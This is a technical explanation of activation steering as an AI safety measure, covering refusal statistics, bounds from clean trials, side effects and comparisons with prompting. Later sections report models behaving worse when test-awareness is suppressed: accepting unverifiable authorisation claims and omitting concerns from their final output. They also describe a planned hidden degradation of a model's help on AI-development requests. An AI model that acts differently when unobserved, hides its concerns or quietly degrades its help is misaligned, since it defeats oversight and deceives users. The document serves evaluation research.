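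Counting only harmful answers overstates how well steering works at layer 27. A random vector at that layer prevents nearly three-quarters as many harmful answers as the refusal vector does, and the refusal vector also makes the assistant refuse 58 harmless requests. If every safe reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′, which measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, falls from 2.4 without steering to 1.8 with steering at layer 27. Steering every token at layer 12 raises it to 3.0.

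Steering at layer 12 also works better than the safety prompt, with 18 fewer harmful answers, though it leads to two more refusals of harmless requests. When the steered model is given the original pages instead of running its own searches, the number of harmful answers rises only from 12 to 15, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the model searching for something different. Steering with a vector for formal language leaves 55 harmful answers, about the same as steering with a random vector.

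The engineers then record 300 new harmful requests. Steering layer 12 at every token leaves 24 failures, or 8%, slightly more than the 6% in the original set. They also try 100 innocent-sounding requests, such as "read me the top result", for which the search returns harmful instructions. The assistant reads out the instructions in 31 cases. Filtering the pages before they reach the language model reduces that number to 7. The engineers therefore choose to combine this steering with the page filter, and record a new set of requests to test the combination.

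### What clean trials can establish

Suppose the combination produces no harmful answers in 300 new trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is about 1%. A system that fails on one request in a hundred would still have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. At that failure rate, an assistant that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day could give ten harmful answers daily. One failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

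This calculation doesn't hold for a site that the engineers chose because it did well in the same trials. Suppose they test 140 combinations of layer and strength on 300 requests each, and every combination has a true failure rate of 1%. On average, about seven of them will have no failures by luck. If the engineers choose one of the seven and report a bound of 1%, they ignore the other 133 combinations they tested. A bound that allows for all 140 choices is ln(140/0.05)/300, or about 2.6%.

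The same thing happens to averages. If all 140 combinations really fail 20% of the time and the engineers test each on 100 separate requests, the best-looking one will typically show about 10 failures. An engineer would think they had found a layer twice as good as the rest. Using the same requests for every combination makes the results more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

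The simplest remedy is to test on fresh data. Bourrel and colleagues recommend computing the vectors on training data, choosing layers and strengths on a second set, and keeping a third set untouched until the final test. They also warn that resampling the data for a chosen setting can't correct for the search used to find it. If engineers change the site because of the final test, they need another new set.

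Three hundred recordings may contain far fewer than 300 independent trials. If ten people each read the same 30 requests, and the voice doesn't affect the outcome, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%. To support a bound for new requests, the test has to vary the requests, not just the speakers or the random seed.

**Inputs chosen to cause failure.** The bound applies to requests drawn at random from the same population as the test, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past the steering, a test of 300 random phrasings would miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. An attacker's attempts also aren't independent, because the attacker can use each refusal to decide what to change next. Testers should therefore report attacks separately, with the time allowed, what the attackers knew about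 the system, and how many attempts they needed. Similarly, the failure rate on a test set made only of requests that defeated the unsteered model doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a revision to its alignment section, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Side effects and transfer

Steering can make a model less capable while its replies stay fluent. In the sweep by Herbster and colleagues, all three steering methods kept coherence at about 87 or higher at their best settings. But at those settings, the simplest method, which adds the same vector to every token, lowered the model's scores on all three general capability tests. The coherence score covers fluency, structure and grammar, so it could not have revealed this loss.

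Their other two methods edit only tokens whose component along the steering direction, ρ, is below a threshold m. One method moves these tokens to a fixed target. The other reflects them across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

In the opening two-dimensional example, the threshold was 1.1 and the request about the email account had a component of 2, so this method would not change it. A disguised version with a component of 0.6 would move to 1.6 when α is 1. Tokens just below the threshold barely move, which may be why the reflection preserved the model's abilities best.

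Selective steering can still affect ordinary text. Moving tokens to a fixed honesty target lowered Llama's capability scores because many tokens in neutral prompts already lay near or below the threshold. The same method did not lower a Qwen model's scores. An engineer who uses a threshold should therefore measure how often the edit switches on during ordinary requests.

Some side effects appear only in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues had a second copy of the model play the user, for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test. All three methods restored the trait, but adding the same vector to every token caused the most repetition of earlier sentences, and the responses it produced became less coherent over the ten turns of the compassion test. Unsteered conversations also became more repetitive, so a tester who didn't include one for comparison would wrongly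 attribute all the added repetition to steering. Herbster and colleagues also cite the *SteeringSafety* benchmark, which found that steering one behaviour often changes others.

The evidence on new inputs is encouraging. The same honesty vector raised the Llama model's score on MASK, a standard honesty test, from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed target and 75.5% with the reflection. On a copy of the model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial data, it raised the score from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively. In a game where two "impostors" must deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and 80% with the reflection. The game is weaker evidence, because the impostors would also lose if steering made them play badly.

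In the invented example, steering raises refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 7%. Suppose the assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Based on the fresh test, steering would prevent about 220 harmful answers a day. If the same increase in refusals held for all harmless requests, steering would also cause about 40,000 extra refusals a day, or about 180 for each harmful answer prevented. The true number would probably be much lower, because the test requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, but measuring it would require a test on ordinary traffic.

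### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A safety prompt is the natural baseline because it needs no access to the model's internal state. Herbster and colleagues cite two results from 2025 in which another method outperformed steering. Wu and colleagues (not the AutoSteer group) found that simple prompts worked better than steering internal states. Wang and colleagues, also a separate group, found that steering made models only slightly more honest and that fine-tuning worked better.

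Herbster and colleagues reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60%, while Wang and colleagues reduced it by 15%. Herbster's group attributes much of the difference to better training data for the vector and a better choice of layer. Both explanations are plausible, but a comparison between two papers can't show how much either factor contributed, or whether a prompt or fine-tuning would have improved as much with the same care.

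Steering the expert routing also had less effect than the best alternative in the vision-language models that Yang, Ding and colleagues compared, but it is only one kind of steering.

Steering has a clearer advantage when someone else controls the prompt. Herbster and colleagues used malicious system prompts, and an operator who can write such a prompt can also delete a safety instruction. When the developer controls the prompt, the fair test is to tune all three options on the same data, set them to refuse the same number of harmless requests, and compare the harmful answers that remain. If a prompt works as well as steering, there is little reason to accept steering's extra risks.

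### Steering in laboratories' own documents

A model may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in real use, so even many clean trials can be misleading. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks its own tests for this by using steering to subtract a vector associated with this recognition and seeing whether behaviour gets worse. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

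Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the method in more detail. The researchers ran 200 scenarios with three vectors related to testing or monitoring and five control vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to either, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it. They subtracted each vector at every layer at once, at a strength of about 1% of the length of a typical state in the middle layer. This was weak enough to leave output quality almost unchanged.

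The vector with the clearest effect came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching. Subtracting it made the model less likely to mention being tested and made it behave worse, especially by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its final output. A judge who read only the reasoning could have missed the failure.

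The controls make the increase in bad behaviour harder to interpret. The main text describes their effects on misaligned behaviour as comparable to or smaller than that vector's, while a caption calls them smaller and less consistent. If a vector about trains can have a comparable effect, part of the increase may come from steering itself rather than what the vector represents. Anthropic also acknowledges that another of its vectors may make the model more conversational and friendly. Because the researchers steered all layers together, the experiment doesn't show which layer to choose.

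Anthropic also named steering vectors as a possible safeguard in a released product. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording of the June card. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or lightweight fine-tuning. Users would not see the change, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the quoted passage, Anthropic didn't specify which method applied to which requests, at what layers or strengths, or how often the safeguard would affect the wrong people. After researchers protested, Anthropic replaced it within two days with a safeguard that passes such requests to an older Opus model. The original safeguard was meant to make answers less useful, so even full details would have revealed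 little about how well steering produces refusals.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes using internal states to look for concealed motives. The section on this work reports readings of those states, which another network translated into ordinary language, but no steering.

### When no site passes

Editing two sites together can work even when editing either one alone fails, as in the Infinity image generator. Engineers have to test the pair as a new intervention, including its side effects, because the first edit changes the states that the second one acts on.

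Some problems are better fixed at an earlier stage. If the encoder discards information needed for the decision, the system needs a better encoder or a separate detector that works on the recording. If the harmful content comes from retrieved pages, filtering those pages is more direct than teaching the language model to ignore them.

Retraining the model through fine-tuning can change how it combines information, which a fixed vector may be unable to do. The retrained model needs the same tests on fresh data, since fine-tuning can also make it refuse more harmless requests.

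**Engineers should check the outputs separately.** In the speech assistant, a classifier could read the reply as text before the final component turns it into sound. The released version of Fable 5.1 relies on separate classifiers that can end a conversation or hand it to a less capable fallback model. Anthropic tested this complete system in about 720 investigations per model and found that switching to the fallback model slightly worsened several safety scores because that model was less aligned, though it was also less able to give seriously harmful help. Engineers should still test the fallback as they would any other stage of the system.

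The combined failure rate of steering and an output check depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose 8% of harmful requests get past the steering and the check misses 10% of harmful answers in general. If the failures are independent, 0.8% of harmful requests get past both. But if the answers that survive steering are the vague, indirect ones that the check also misses, up to 8% could get through. Testing the check on the steered model's answers measures how often it misses the harmful ones that remain.

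If none of these options makes an edit reliable, engineers should not rely on steering for safety. They can keep the edit as an extra precaution if its side effects are small, but they should decide whether the system is safe enough to release by testing it with steering switched off.
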